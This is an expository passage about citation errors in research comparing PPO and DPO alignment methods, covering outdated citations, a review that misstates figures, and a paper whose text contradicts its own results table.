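Papers can also keep citing an old result after later work has challenged it. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) cites the DPO paper as evidence that PPO performs worse than DPO, more than a year after the two 2024 studies found the opposite. The DPO paper supports that claim for summarisation but not for dialogue, where it had no working PPO model.

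Summaries of earlier work can introduce new errors too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, fairly describes the comparison between PPO and DPO as nuanced. It also credits Ivison and colleagues with showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are high quality. But in their results, PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, and its lead was no larger on any other dataset. The two methods came closest on Anthropic's data, where both scored several points lower than on UltraFeedback.

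The same review gives PPO's advantage over DPO as 2.5%. In the original paper, this is the largest gain in mathematics, and the average over all benchmarks and datasets is 0.7 points. A reader who took 2.5% as the general figure would overstate PPO's average lead more than threefold.

A paper's text can contradict its own results. Ivison and colleagues write of their Llama 3 models that DPO performed better than PPO, as in their other experiments. But their table shows PPO ahead by 0.8 points with the small reward model and 1.7 with the large one, and PPO also led in their other experiments, so the sentence is almost certainly a slip. Anyone who borrows a baseline score should therefore take it from the original results table.
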